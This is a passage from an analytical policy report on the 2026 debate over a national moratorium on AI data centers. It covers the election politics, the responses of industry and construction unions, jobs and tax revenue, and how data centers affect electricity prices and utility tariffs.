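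Roberts held this view before the defeat. In an interview from July or earlier, excerpted in Grabien's *Kevin Roberts on Data Centers*, he agreed that the United States must win the AI race against China but said policymakers and executives were "running roughshod" over people whose electric bills had gone up. He did not ask for a national halt in either set of remarks. He wanted his party to stop siding with the companies against their neighbors, which is compatible with almost any policy on construction.

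Steve Bannon, who helped run Trump's 2016 campaign and now hosts the *War Room* show, goes further in opposing the industry. Symons, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that Bannon spends 75 percent of his time fighting data centers and AI. He also writes that Bannon drew a lesson similar to Roberts's from the election, citing a post on X by Bannon's show.

Symons thinks Republican strategists hope to run as populist outsiders in 2028 against Democrats who helped the technology companies. He was writing to persuade House Democrats to vote against BAAJA, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Both men spoke before the House Democrats' press conference, and their advice conflicts with what Trump was still saying three days after it.

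### Candidates who broke with the White House

Many Republican candidates had tried to change course on data centers before the election. In *The GOP's Data Center Panic*, published on 25 August, Elliott (2026) described this shift in Texas, Michigan and Florida, less than a year after state leaders of both parties had competed to attract data centers with incentives. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million that year on advertisements that mentioned data centers, and both parties had run them, according to an NPR count in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

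Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a moratorium and lost. A pollster named Buchanan explained the reasoning of candidates like Rogers in RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*. Buchanan wanted the White House to adopt "a compassionate tone" and replace voluntary pledges with strict guardrails. He thought candidates had to set their own positions if it didn't.

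Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also lost, despite announcing a pause during the campaign. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium that would last until the legislature could pass protections. Her campaign website called Abbott's pause "a scam" that he would probably lift right after the election. Hawking (2026) reported on 27 November, in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, that he had lifted it. Developers in Texas therefore have until January, when Hinojosa takes office, to seek approvals. Abbott lifted the pause after the House Democrats' press conference, but it was a state policy, and nothing suggests that he was responding to them.

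A more common position was "local control". Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan ran advertisements saying voters should decide on data centers, "not Washington", and opposed proposals to "nationalize" the decision. Like Trump's remarks about Texas, this is an argument against a national moratorium, but it applies equally to a federal law that stops towns from refusing a data center.

The House had passed something close to that in May 2025. Its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Barrett and several others who later campaigned on local control were among the 215 Republicans who voted for it, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*. The Senate removed this provision before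 the bill became law.

The Center, which is close to the Democratic Party, argues that the ban would have covered data centers. The text doesn't mention them, but it defines an AI system to include "hardware" and any "utility" that runs on AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, gave the same warning at the time. General laws that treat AI the same as everything else were exempt, so a county could probably have kept a zoning rule for all large industrial buildings, but not one that barred only AI data centers. Because the package was so large, a vote for it is weak evidence of what a member thought about the ban. The vote in the Energy and Commerce Committee is better evidence. The committee voted 29 to 24 against an amendment to remove the ban, and Evans was among the Republicans who voted to keep it.

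### Did data centers cost Republicans seats?

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by 6 November, with some ballots still to count. Aronoff points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign of data centers' role. Republicans lose seats for many reasons in a landslide that size, so the result in one district cannot show how much data centers mattered.

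Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect with a scorecard that rates each member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted by 4 November, 13 were boosters. It concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose, but it gave no figure for the Republicans who won. If about 87 percent of them were also boosters, then boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. On data centers specifically, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97, so a bad year for Republicans would produce many defeated boosters whatever voters thought of data centers. The Senate part also contains errors. Newsweek reports two of five defeated incumbents as 60 percent, and one of the losing boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member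 running for the Senate.

Another analysis, by a group called Humans First, found that Republican counties with data center projects swung away from the party (Fox News, *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms*, 2026). The whole country moved toward the Democrats that year, so the swing alone is weak evidence that the projects hurt Republicans. It would be good evidence if those counties swung more than similar counties without projects.

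*The Centre Cannot Hold* (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. People often name an issue as important when they would have voted the same way without it, so the figure does not show how many changed sides. *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026), from the energy and climate news site Heatmap, concludes that data centers probably did not flip many votes.

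The issue is also hard to separate from the cost of living. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that voters saw data center builders get tax breaks while their own utility bills rose. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Senator Darline Graham in an advertisement as "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than about living expenses. Graham lost, but the advertisement appealed to anger about prices as well as data centers.

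Taking a tougher line on data centers did not reliably save Republicans. Evans and Husted, who led the effort to make data centers pay their own way, both lost, as did Rogers and Abbott, who backed pauses. All four may have taken these positions because they were already in trouble, so their defeats do not prove that doing so was a mistake. Research by the consultancy Milltown Partners suggests another reason the tougher line did not save them. According to ThinkLabour and colleagues, it found that Democratic voters reward a candidate's opposition to data centers four times as much as Republican voters do. A Republican who turns against the industry may therefore gain little support from Republican voters, while the voters who care most can already choose a Democrat.

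The Republicans who return in January will come mostly from safer seats, and many have more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger than from a Democrat. Hawley is unlikely to find many colleagues willing to vote for a halt unless Roberts and Bannon can turn Republican primary voters against data centers.

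## How did AI companies, data center developers and construction unions respond?

The AI industry and the construction unions do not appear to have commented on the 17 November press conference. No reply has surfaced from the building trades unions, the Data Center Coalition (the main trade group for data center owners), or two other industry groups, the American Infrastructure Alliance and the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also do not appear to have responded, though a company could have answered a reporter's question without attracting much notice.

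*Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) reported on 3 December from a Boston conference held by Rockwell Automation, an industrial equipment maker. An expert there said that policies that make data center owners pay utility costs and restrict their use of clean water would ease local concerns and ultimately help projects. The expert was arguing for regulating construction instead of stopping it, but does not seem to have been responding to the House Democrats.

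### Earlier statements on the moratorium bill

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposed the moratorium bill before its sponsors formally announced it. Cy McNeill, the group's senior director of federal affairs, said in March that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity", eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, cut local tax revenue by billions of dollars and raise costs for families. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* also quotes him warning that a halt "risks rationing access to digital services".

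The bill would let existing data centers keep running, so nobody would lose internet service when it took effect. But demand for computing keeps growing, and the bill would block new large liquid-cooled sites whether or not they run AI, so ordinary cloud computing could run short after a few years. Companies could reduce the shortage by building air-cooled sites with racks that use less power, which the bill would allow unless they run AI at scale.

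The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes restrictions on technology, criticized the bill in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up* (Omaar, 2026). Omaar argued that the bill is based on worries about existential risk, household costs and jobs, and that none of these, "pursued in good faith", leads to a halt in construction. Omaar thinks the sponsors started with the moratorium and then looked for reasons.

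This criticism is fair about power bills, since a rule about who pays would address them more directly. It is weaker against the bill's warnings about AI, because the sponsors want the halt to pressure Congress and the companies, and it could do that without fixing anything itself. A better objection might be that much of the pressure would fall on construction workers, who have no say in how Congress regulates AI.

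### The reaction to New York's pause

The closest precedent for a national halt is New York's pause of July 2026. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Long and Webb that "the concern is real and it moved fast". He said the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent, because developers now had to assume that any state could do the same. Caleb Max, the head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, said things would get "a lot worse" if the industry didn't "wake up quick" and start solving the problem.

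Builders also objected to New York's moratorium. Thibault (2026), in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*, quoted a building expert who said the order "sends a hell of a message". Two days later, Matthew Aracich, who leads the building trades council on Long Island, published *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (2026) in Newsday. He agreed that questions about the grid, bills and water "deserve serious answers", but argued that the state already had regulatory safeguards and that the pause put Long Island at a competitive disadvantage.

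A national halt would not put Long Island at a disadvantage to Ohio, because Ohio would have to stop too. The equivalent worry is that the work would go abroad, as Trump says it would.

Hoefer was right about the precedent. Texas announced its own pause within weeks, and by December nine governors or governors-elect had promised or imposed one, according to the Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*, which cites Bloomberg. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reported that after the election, analysts thought about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2028 was at risk of delay.

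Bousquin (2026), in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*, found in late October that the largest companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite the state restrictions. They could do so partly because most states were still open to them. The mild effect of New York's pause on the industry is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a national pause.

### How many jobs would a halt cost?

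McNeill said that data centers supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023, a figure from a study that the accounting firm PwC did for the Data Center Coalition. PwC counted about 600,000 of those jobs in the industry itself. The rest were at its suppliers, or at shops and other businesses where employees of the industry and its suppliers spent their wages.

The direct figure is roughly in line with official statistics. The Census Bureau counted about 500,000 workers in 2023 in the category that includes data centers, but that category also includes web hosting and data processing firms, many of whose employees work in ordinary offices. The indirect jobs are much harder to verify. Studies of this kind usually count gross employment, so an electrician's job is counted as supported by data centers even if the electrician would otherwise have wired a hospital.

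The best independent evidence on how many jobs a single data center creates is from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which does research for the state legislature, found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center needs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Once the building is running, it employs about 50 people full-time, about half of them contractors. The commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, mostly through construction.

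Critics can fairly conclude that a data center brings a town few lasting jobs. Curi writes that jobs "won't be enough" to win communities over because they are temporary. But if most of the jobs are in construction, the moratorium bill would eliminate most of them, and quickly, because it would stop work on half-finished sites.

McNeill's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of lost jobs is therefore believable if it counts everyone who would have to leave a building site or a supplier, but the net loss would probably be smaller. Electricians and pipefitters are scarce in much of the country, so many could move to power plants, factories or hospitals, perhaps for less pay. Workers in remote places, where one data center is by far the largest project, would have a harder time finding other work.

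### Who gets the tax revenue?

McNeill also said that data centers generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, which he linked to schools, roads and local tax relief. That total, from PwC, covers federal, state and local taxes, along with taxes paid by suppliers and their workers, so only part of it can have gone to the places that host data centers.

The money is still very important to some of those places. The Virginia commission looked at five localities with an established data center industry and found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Curi mentions $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Louisiana after Meta built a large data center there. The small permanent workforce is even an advantage for local budgets, because a data center pays taxes without bringing in many families who need schools and roads.

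State budgets often do worse. Virginia gave up about $928 million in fiscal year 2023 by exempting data centers from sales tax. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to such exemptions. A county can therefore profit from a data center while taxpayers elsewhere in the state cover some of the cost. The exemption isn't a pure loss if the company would otherwise have built in another state. But the moratorium bill calls for a national rule against subsidies, under which states could no longer compete this way.

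A halt would also affect tax revenue from existing data centers. In places such as northern Virginia, much of the tax falls on the computers inside the building, which lose value within a few years. Owners normally replace them, which raises the taxable value again. The moratorium bill's ban on upgrades might prevent this, so a county that depends on the tax could lose a large part of its income even if all its data centers stayed open.

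### Investment and demand for computing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, mainly data center construction in the United States, according to *Tech giants are promising hosts more money and fewer secrets* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Southpoint Access. But much of the cost of an AI data center is chips and servers, many of them made in Asia, so American builders and towns receive far less than the full amount.

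The companies say they have to build because customers want more AI. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* gives growing demand as the reason the company is looking for sites beyond its initial goal of 10 gigawatts. That goal is 500 times the size threshold in the moratorium bill's physical test.

With demand this high, a halt would make computing scarcer and probably more expensive. The companies' customers would see that as a drawback, but it is part of the aim for supporters who want AI to slow down until Congress has regulated it. These supporters doubt that AI products are safe, and people buying them doesn't show that they are.

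A moratorium would probably hurt OpenAI more than Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three already own many data centers and could charge more for the space in them, while OpenAI depends heavily on sites that its partners have yet to finish. This may be one reason OpenAI has campaigned so actively against moratoriums.

### Why the building trades oppose a halt

On 28 September five construction unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data center developer that Blackstone owns, in a new campaign group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group described itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business on the subject (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, insulators and iron workers.

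Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance wants to agree on standards for data centers with state and local officials in 2027 to prevent moratoriums. It is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, said "blanket bans" on necessary infrastructure would set back the economy and "threaten good middle-class jobs". He did not name the moratorium bill, but his criticism would apply to a national halt.

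The alliance's poll in Ohio found that 67 percent of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably. The group said a majority became favorable when data centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. That result depends on people believing the promises, which many Americans do not.

Construction workers depend on new projects more than most people do. An electrician's job at a data center ends when the building is finished, and a whole career can consist of such temporary jobs. A halt to construction would interrupt that work. The moratorium bill promises union jobs with strong labor standards at any data center built afterwards, but that would do little for someone who is out of work until Congress agrees on how to regulate AI.

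Few office and service workers earn anything from data center construction, they pay the same power bills as everyone else, and AI may eventually do parts of their jobs. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026) reports that some unions in the state want more data centers and others want a moratorium, although the disagreement had not yet caused major rifts as of October. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reports similar strains over the building trades' partnership with business.

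A week after the midterms, the labor organizer Stephen Lerner called on unions to join the opposition to data centers. In an essay reprinted by Portside as *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he told them they had to choose "now" whether to be on the right side of history. Jacobin's August article is more modest, arguing that growing public opposition to AI puts construction unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies on safety, job protection and profit sharing.

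The unions have already used this position to secure work. OpenAI says that the developers of a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, signed a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation that most construction unions belong to. Such agreements give unions a reason to defend projects before hostile county boards. The threat of a moratorium probably helps unions get these agreements, since developers most need allies when they might lose their permits. If a moratorium passed, the unions would have nothing to negotiate over.

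### What companies have offered communities

Technology companies began making concessions before the election. On 22 October, Levy and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* that the companies were promising to take fewer taxpayer handouts, keep fewer secrets or give more money to places that accept their data centers. Devi Thomas of Google would not call the opposition a "backlash", but said early public consultation was increasingly important.

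The main offers up to that point and in the days after the vote were:

- Amazon published a Data Center Commitment in October. It promised backup diesel generators with a better environmental rating and more disclosure of energy and water use. Curi reports that it also set aside $1 billion for host communities over five years.
- Microsoft said in January that it would not ask local governments to reduce its property taxes, and promised to replace more water than its data centers use.
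- Amazon, Google and Microsoft all said they had stopped requiring government officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.
- OpenAI released a "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint" on 5 November, along with tens of millions of dollars for school lunches, parks, first responders and other local needs.

OpenAI announced its pledges two days after the election and twelve days before the press conference. *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company said it had been working on them before the vote, which is plausible because its competitors had made theirs in October or earlier. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Curi that the new name, "compute campus", was meant to "provoke that conversation" about what data centers can do for a community. Some policymakers and consumer advocates called it a gimmick.

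The end of non-disclosure agreements may matter more than the money. Companies have often used code names and local developers to conceal their involvement, so residents learned about a project only when it appeared on the agenda for a vote and had little time to study it. Anita Verma-Lallian, who develops data centers in Arizona, told Levy and Huamani that the secrecy "raises people's suspicion".

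It is unclear how far the practice has ended. An October report by Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts found that major technology companies were still using non-disclosure agreements and seeking billions in tax breaks, and were not covering the full infrastructure costs of their data centers. The two accounts could both be accurate if only some companies have changed, or if the agreements now bind landowners and utilities instead of officials.

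The sums are small compared with the construction budgets. Amazon's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, shared among all its host communities. In Ohio, OpenAI is offering about 844,000 students up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool. That is about $100 each, and the credits cost OpenAI less than their face value to supply.

Press accounts of these offers focus much more on money and water than on noise, though noise is one of the most common complaints from neighbors. In *'It's impossible to build without them'*, Huamani (2026) reported that Sam Burleigh, who helped start a residents' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, dismissed the commitments as "propaganda". A town can protect itself against broken promises by writing the developer's commitments into a permit or contract. Some of the new state leaders campaigned on such binding agreements.

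### Lobbying and campaign money

Voters approved restrictions on data centers in 43 of 44 ballot measures on 3 November, with an average of 75 percent in favor, according to Curi. Newsweek counted slightly fewer measures and also found only one defeat. John Ashford, who runs the public affairs firm Hawthorn Group, told Edwards on 12 November that the industry faced "a fundamentally new political reality" and would have to work with communities and the new lawmakers. The ballot results support his view, though his firm sells help with this kind of work.

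The industry still wants faster construction. The Data Center Working Group, which works with opponents of the build-out, says companies are pushing for state laws to fast-track data centers. In Washington, business groups and construction unions praised BAAJA, the permitting bill.

AI companies and investors had also put a lot of money into the elections, though mostly to influence laws on AI itself. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes state AI laws it considers too strict. Meta had committed $65 million to state races by February 2026. Those figures predate most of the campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

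Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Lansing (2026) writes in *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* that the candidates Anthropic helped to fund had "mixed results". They included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law and later won a House seat in San Francisco. The moratorium bill's conditions also include stronger federal rules on AI, so Anthropic is funding candidates who may support part of what the bill's sponsors want, even though it needs new data centers as much as its competitors do.

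## What do utilities say, and would a halt lower power bills?

No utility, utility association or grid operator appears to have replied directly to the 17 November press conference, and the main associations don't seem to have taken a public position on a national halt before it. In 2026 the associations mostly said that they want to connect data centers and that customers this large can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. McGovern and Pingree argued that data centers make it more expensive. Who is right depends on what it costs to serve a data center and who pays, which differ by region.

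### What power companies and grid operators have said

The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) represents investor-owned utilities, which supply nearly 250 million Americans. In March it told federal regulators that its members were preparing to connect at least 39 gigawatts of data centers, factories and other large customers, according to Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* (2026). EEI's president, Drew Maloney, said, "We don't want existing ratepayers to bear the burden of new data centers," in a podcast interview that EEI (2026) publicized on 19 May. He thought data centers could lower rates "when it's done right".

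Two months later, on 23 July, the association was more confident. When the White House expanded its ratepayer pledge that day, EEI's *America’s Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (2026) cited several reports as evidence that data centers "are not driving up electric bills".

The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) and the American Public Power Association (APPA), which represent utilities without shareholders, wrote to Senate committee leaders in support of BAAJA before it passed. They supported it because slow federal permits delay the plants and lines their members need as demand grows. After the House vote on 1 December, EPSA, the competitive power producers' association, also welcomed the bill in *Competitive Power Suppliers Applaud House Passage of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Neither statement was a reply to the House Democrats.

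Individual companies spoke mainly to investors:

- A week before the election, Garrick Rochow, who runs the Michigan utility CMS Energy, blamed political "spin" for permitting setbacks, Martucci (2026) reported in *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms*. Michigan then elected Will Lawrence, who spoke at the press conference.
- Three days after the election, Penrod (2026) reported in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* that Duke was keeping its $103 billion spending plan, much of it for new gas plants.
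- On the same day James Burke, the head of the power producer Vistra, said that requests to connect to the grid "were overstated across the country" because of speculation by developers, according to Howland (2026) in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*.

By 25 November, utility executives had gone from promoting their data center pipelines to stressing affordability and good relations with incoming officials, according to Lutz's *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (2026). Companies usually hold most of their third-quarter earnings calls by mid-November, so the executives were probably reacting to the election. Shares of power producers fell sharply on the day of the press conference, but Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) linked the fall to investors' doubts about AI demand ahead of Nvidia's earnings and Anthropic's stock-market debut.

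Grid operators balance supply and demand across a region and run its power market. The Texas operator, ERCOT, postponed a review of connection requests in August after Governor Abbott called for an audit of the data centers in its queue. The requests total an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the most power Texas has ever used at once, so Burke is surely right that developers will never build many of these projects.

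In January, the board of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., decided that new large customers should either bring their own power supply or accept that PJM may cut them off when power is scarce. That would let data centers connect without waiting for enough new plants to serve them at all hours.

### How utilities profit from data centers

State regulators generally let an investor-owned utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on what it has invested:

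allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants, lines and other equipment after depreciation. Customers pay for fuel and wages at cost, so a utility increases its profit mainly by buying more equipment. Suppose it builds a $1 billion power plant, half of it with shareholders' money, and regulators allow a 10 percent return on that half. The shareholders earn about $50 million in the first year, and a little less each year as the plant loses value.

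Regulators may refuse to let a utility charge customers for an unnecessary plant, which limits what it can build. Data centers create a need for new plants and bring in new revenue to help pay for them. In February, Argus Media's *US utilities boost capex plans to records on AI demand* (2026) reported that Dominion had raised its five-year spending plan to $65 billion and Southern Company had raised its plan to $81 billion.

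A halt would put some of that growth at risk. On the day of the press conference, Wilden (2026) reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the analytics firm Orennia saw new risk to 191 gigawatts of planned data centers after the midterms, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The estimate concerned the election results, not the moratorium bill.

Companies such as Vistra that sell power at market prices gain in another way, because higher demand can raise the price of power from their existing plants. Cooperatives and public utilities have no shareholders and less reason to build for the sake of building. Investor-owned utilities and power producers have a clear financial interest in saying that data centers are good for customers, though they may still be right.

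### A worked example

Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and sells 10,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, so power costs an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A data center then buys another 4,000 GWh a year.

If serving the data center adds $200 million to the grid's costs, the total is $1,200 million for 14,000 GWh, and the average price falls to about 8.6 cents. This can happen when the grid has spare capacity, because the new customer helps pay for lines and plants that already exist. If serving it adds $600 million, perhaps because the utility has to build a new plant, the average rises to about 11.4 cents. The average stays the same if the added cost is $400 million, which is what 4,000 GWh costs at the old price.

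The price that other customers pay depends on the policy:

| Policy | Data center adds $200 million | Data center adds $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the average price | 8.6 cents | 11.4 cents |
| A halt keeps the data center from opening | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| The data center pays its full added cost | 10 cents | 10 cents |

For a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year, a halt saves about $143 a year in the expensive case and costs about $143 in the cheap one. If data centers had to pay their full added cost, the household would pay 10 cents per kWh, the same as under a halt, but the data center would still be built. The data center would pay 5 cents per kWh in the cheap case and 15 cents in the expensive one. Regulators could do better for other customers by also charging the data center at least the old average price. In the cheap case, it would then pay $400 million for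 a service that costs $200 million, and everyone else's price would fall to 8 cents.

A rule only protects people this well if it covers every cost, and the effect on market prices is easy to miss. Suppose the data center pays for all its own equipment, but its demand raises the market price of power from existing plants by 2 cents, to 12 cents. Other customers then pay an extra $200 million to the owners of those plants. A halt would prevent that, but a rule covering only new equipment would not.

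Utilities may also build for a data center that never opens. If the utility has taken on the full $600 million a year but sells no extra power, everyone else pays 16 cents. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for the Southern Environmental Law Center, concluded that other ratepayers would probably have to pay if demand falls short of the forecasts.

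A halt could cause this problem. The moratorium bill would stop half-finished data centers, including some that utilities have already begun building for. If the utility in the example had committed to $200 million a year when construction stopped, the price would be 12 cents. A contract might require the developer to pay instead, but the developer could argue that a legal ban releases it from the contract.

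### Capacity prices in PJM

Data centers have already raised market prices in PJM. To secure enough power, PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and customers pay for that commitment through their bills. In general, every plant that clears the auction gets the same price. New plants take years to build, so when supply is tight, a small rise in demand can raise the price of every megawatt. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to about $270 the next year, and to about $330 in each of the two years after that.

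Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimated how much of the cost data centers caused. It reran each auction with the plants' actual offers but without the data centers, both existing and forecast, and compared the results. By January 2026 it had done this for three years of supply:

- For 2025–26, data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of $14.7 billion, or 63 percent.
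- For 2026–27, they accounted for $7.3 billion of $16.1 billion, or 45 percent.
- For 2027–28, they accounted for $6.5 billion of $16.4 billion, or 40 percent.

The total is $23.1 billion, nearly half of what customers will pay for capacity over the three years. Spread evenly over the region's 67 million people, it comes to about $115 per person each year, although businesses, including data centers, pay much of it. In the last two auctions, PJM capped the price and set a floor, which limited how far apart the results with and without data centers could be, so the falling percentages do not mean that data centers mattered less.

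The method probably overstates the long-run effect, because it assumes that the same plants would have been available without data centers. With less demand and lower prices, some owners might have closed their plants. Data centers had such a large effect partly because old plants were retiring and PJM had changed how it counts each plant's contribution. But data centers clearly raised the price, and consumers were paying partly for forecast demand, including demand from data centers that developers may never build.

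A halt would not lower bills quickly. PJM's auctions have largely fixed capacity prices through at least May 2028, and existing data centers would keep running. The December 2025 auction left PJM about 6,600 megawatts short of its reliability target, so prices could stay high for some time even if no more data centers opened. The main benefit would come later, as new power plants caught up with slower-growing demand.

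### Have data centers raised retail prices elsewhere?

Up to 2024, rising demand seems to have lowered average prices in most of the country. In a study published in 2025, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared how retail prices changed in each state between 2019 and 2024. Prices tended to rise less or fall in states where demand grew faster, and 10 percent more demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. In North Dakota, data centers helped raise demand by nearly 40 percent, and the inflation-adjusted price fell. The researchers attributed price increases mostly to other causes, such as replacing old poles and wires, storms, wildfires and the cost of natural gas.

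This is evidence against Food & Water Watch's claim that data centers caused much of the rise in rates over that period, but it is weaker evidence that households gained. Large customers usually pay less per kWh than households, so the average price can fall when a data center arrives even if nobody's bill falls. In the worked example, the data center pays 5 cents, everyone else still pays 10, and the average drops to 8.6 cents. Many grids also had spare capacity for much of the period, which made new customers cheap to serve.

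More recent work reaches similar conclusions about the past. The consultancy E3, which has also studied data center rates for Amazon, found "no quantitative evidence to date" that other customers had historically subsidized data centers. But E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (May 2026) lists data centers among several causes of higher capacity prices and notes that the effect on customers will depend on how utilities divide the costs. EEI says reports from Columbia University, Brattle and the research institute EPRI all found that large customers push rates down. It qualifies its account of two older studies, including one from Lawrence Berkeley, saying they found that customers were largely protected "outside the PJM Interconnection region".

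There is also some evidence of cost-shifting, again mostly from PJM. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had spread about $4.3 billion in data center connection costs across all their customers in 2024. Data centers pay part of that through their own bills, so the amount shifted to others is smaller.

Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that the state's data centers were paying their full cost of service under the rates at the time. It also expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. These findings are a good reason not to treat studies of the past as forecasts, because a utility uses its cheap spare capacity first, and after that each new data center needs new plants and lines.

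Bills have been rising fast since the period Wiser and colleagues studied. In 2025 the average American electric bill rose more than 2.5 times as fast as inflation, according to S&P Global. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* cites a projection by the consultancy ICF that residential rates will rise 15 to 40 percent by 2030 unless utilities change how they charge large customers.

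Some utilities cite lower bills or promises of them. Georgia regulators approved a plan to cut rates by about $50 a year per customer, and Iowa regulators approved a five-year freeze for Alliant Energy's households. EEI credits data centers and other large customers for both. S&P Global reported that Entergy, which serves several southern states, estimated in February that its data center agreements would offset about $5 billion in rates over the life of the contracts, or more than $5 a month for an average household. By July the estimate had grown to $7 billion for three states. These are Entergy's own forecasts, and customers will get the full amount only if the data centers keep paying for many years.

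### Special tariffs for very large customers

A tariff is a published set of prices and terms that a regulator has approved. Utilities have begun to write "large-load" tariffs for customers above a certain size, often 25 to 100 megawatts. A typical one requires a data center to pay for most of the power it reserved even if it uses less, sign up for ten years or more, pay a fee if it leaves early, and put up collateral in case it goes bankrupt.

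E3 counted at least 38 new tariffs of this kind between 2018 and 2026, and 30 of them came in the last two years. EEI counts "fair share agreements", a looser category, in 24 states.

One of the best tests so far is a tariff from AEP Ohio, which runs power lines in much of the state. In March 2023 the utility stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio because it did not have enough lines. It lifted this local moratorium after regulators approved the tariff in July 2025. New data centers above 25 megawatts must now pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Most of the projects that disappeared were presumably speculative, and the utility no longer has to plan lines for them.

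AEP Ohio's halt is also a small precedent for a moratorium that ends when a rule is in place. Ending it required only one tariff, which regulators could approve, but it still lasted more than two years.

It is too early to know how much these tariffs save households, because most are new and few data centers have tested them by closing early. AEP Ohio's tariff also doesn't address PJM's capacity prices, since the utility delivers power but doesn't generate it. Contracts can be weak too. In September federal regulators rejected Chicago utility ComEd's attempt to cancel a contract with a planned $20 billion data center. The developer had backed the contract with a letter of credit for one dollar, according to Utility Dive's *FERC rejects ComEd’s data center cancellation* (2026).

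Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) names the utility profit model as one complication in these efforts. A strict tariff drives away projects, which removes the utility's incentive to build. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that public tariffs govern all terms utilities offer large customers, which would rule out private deals.

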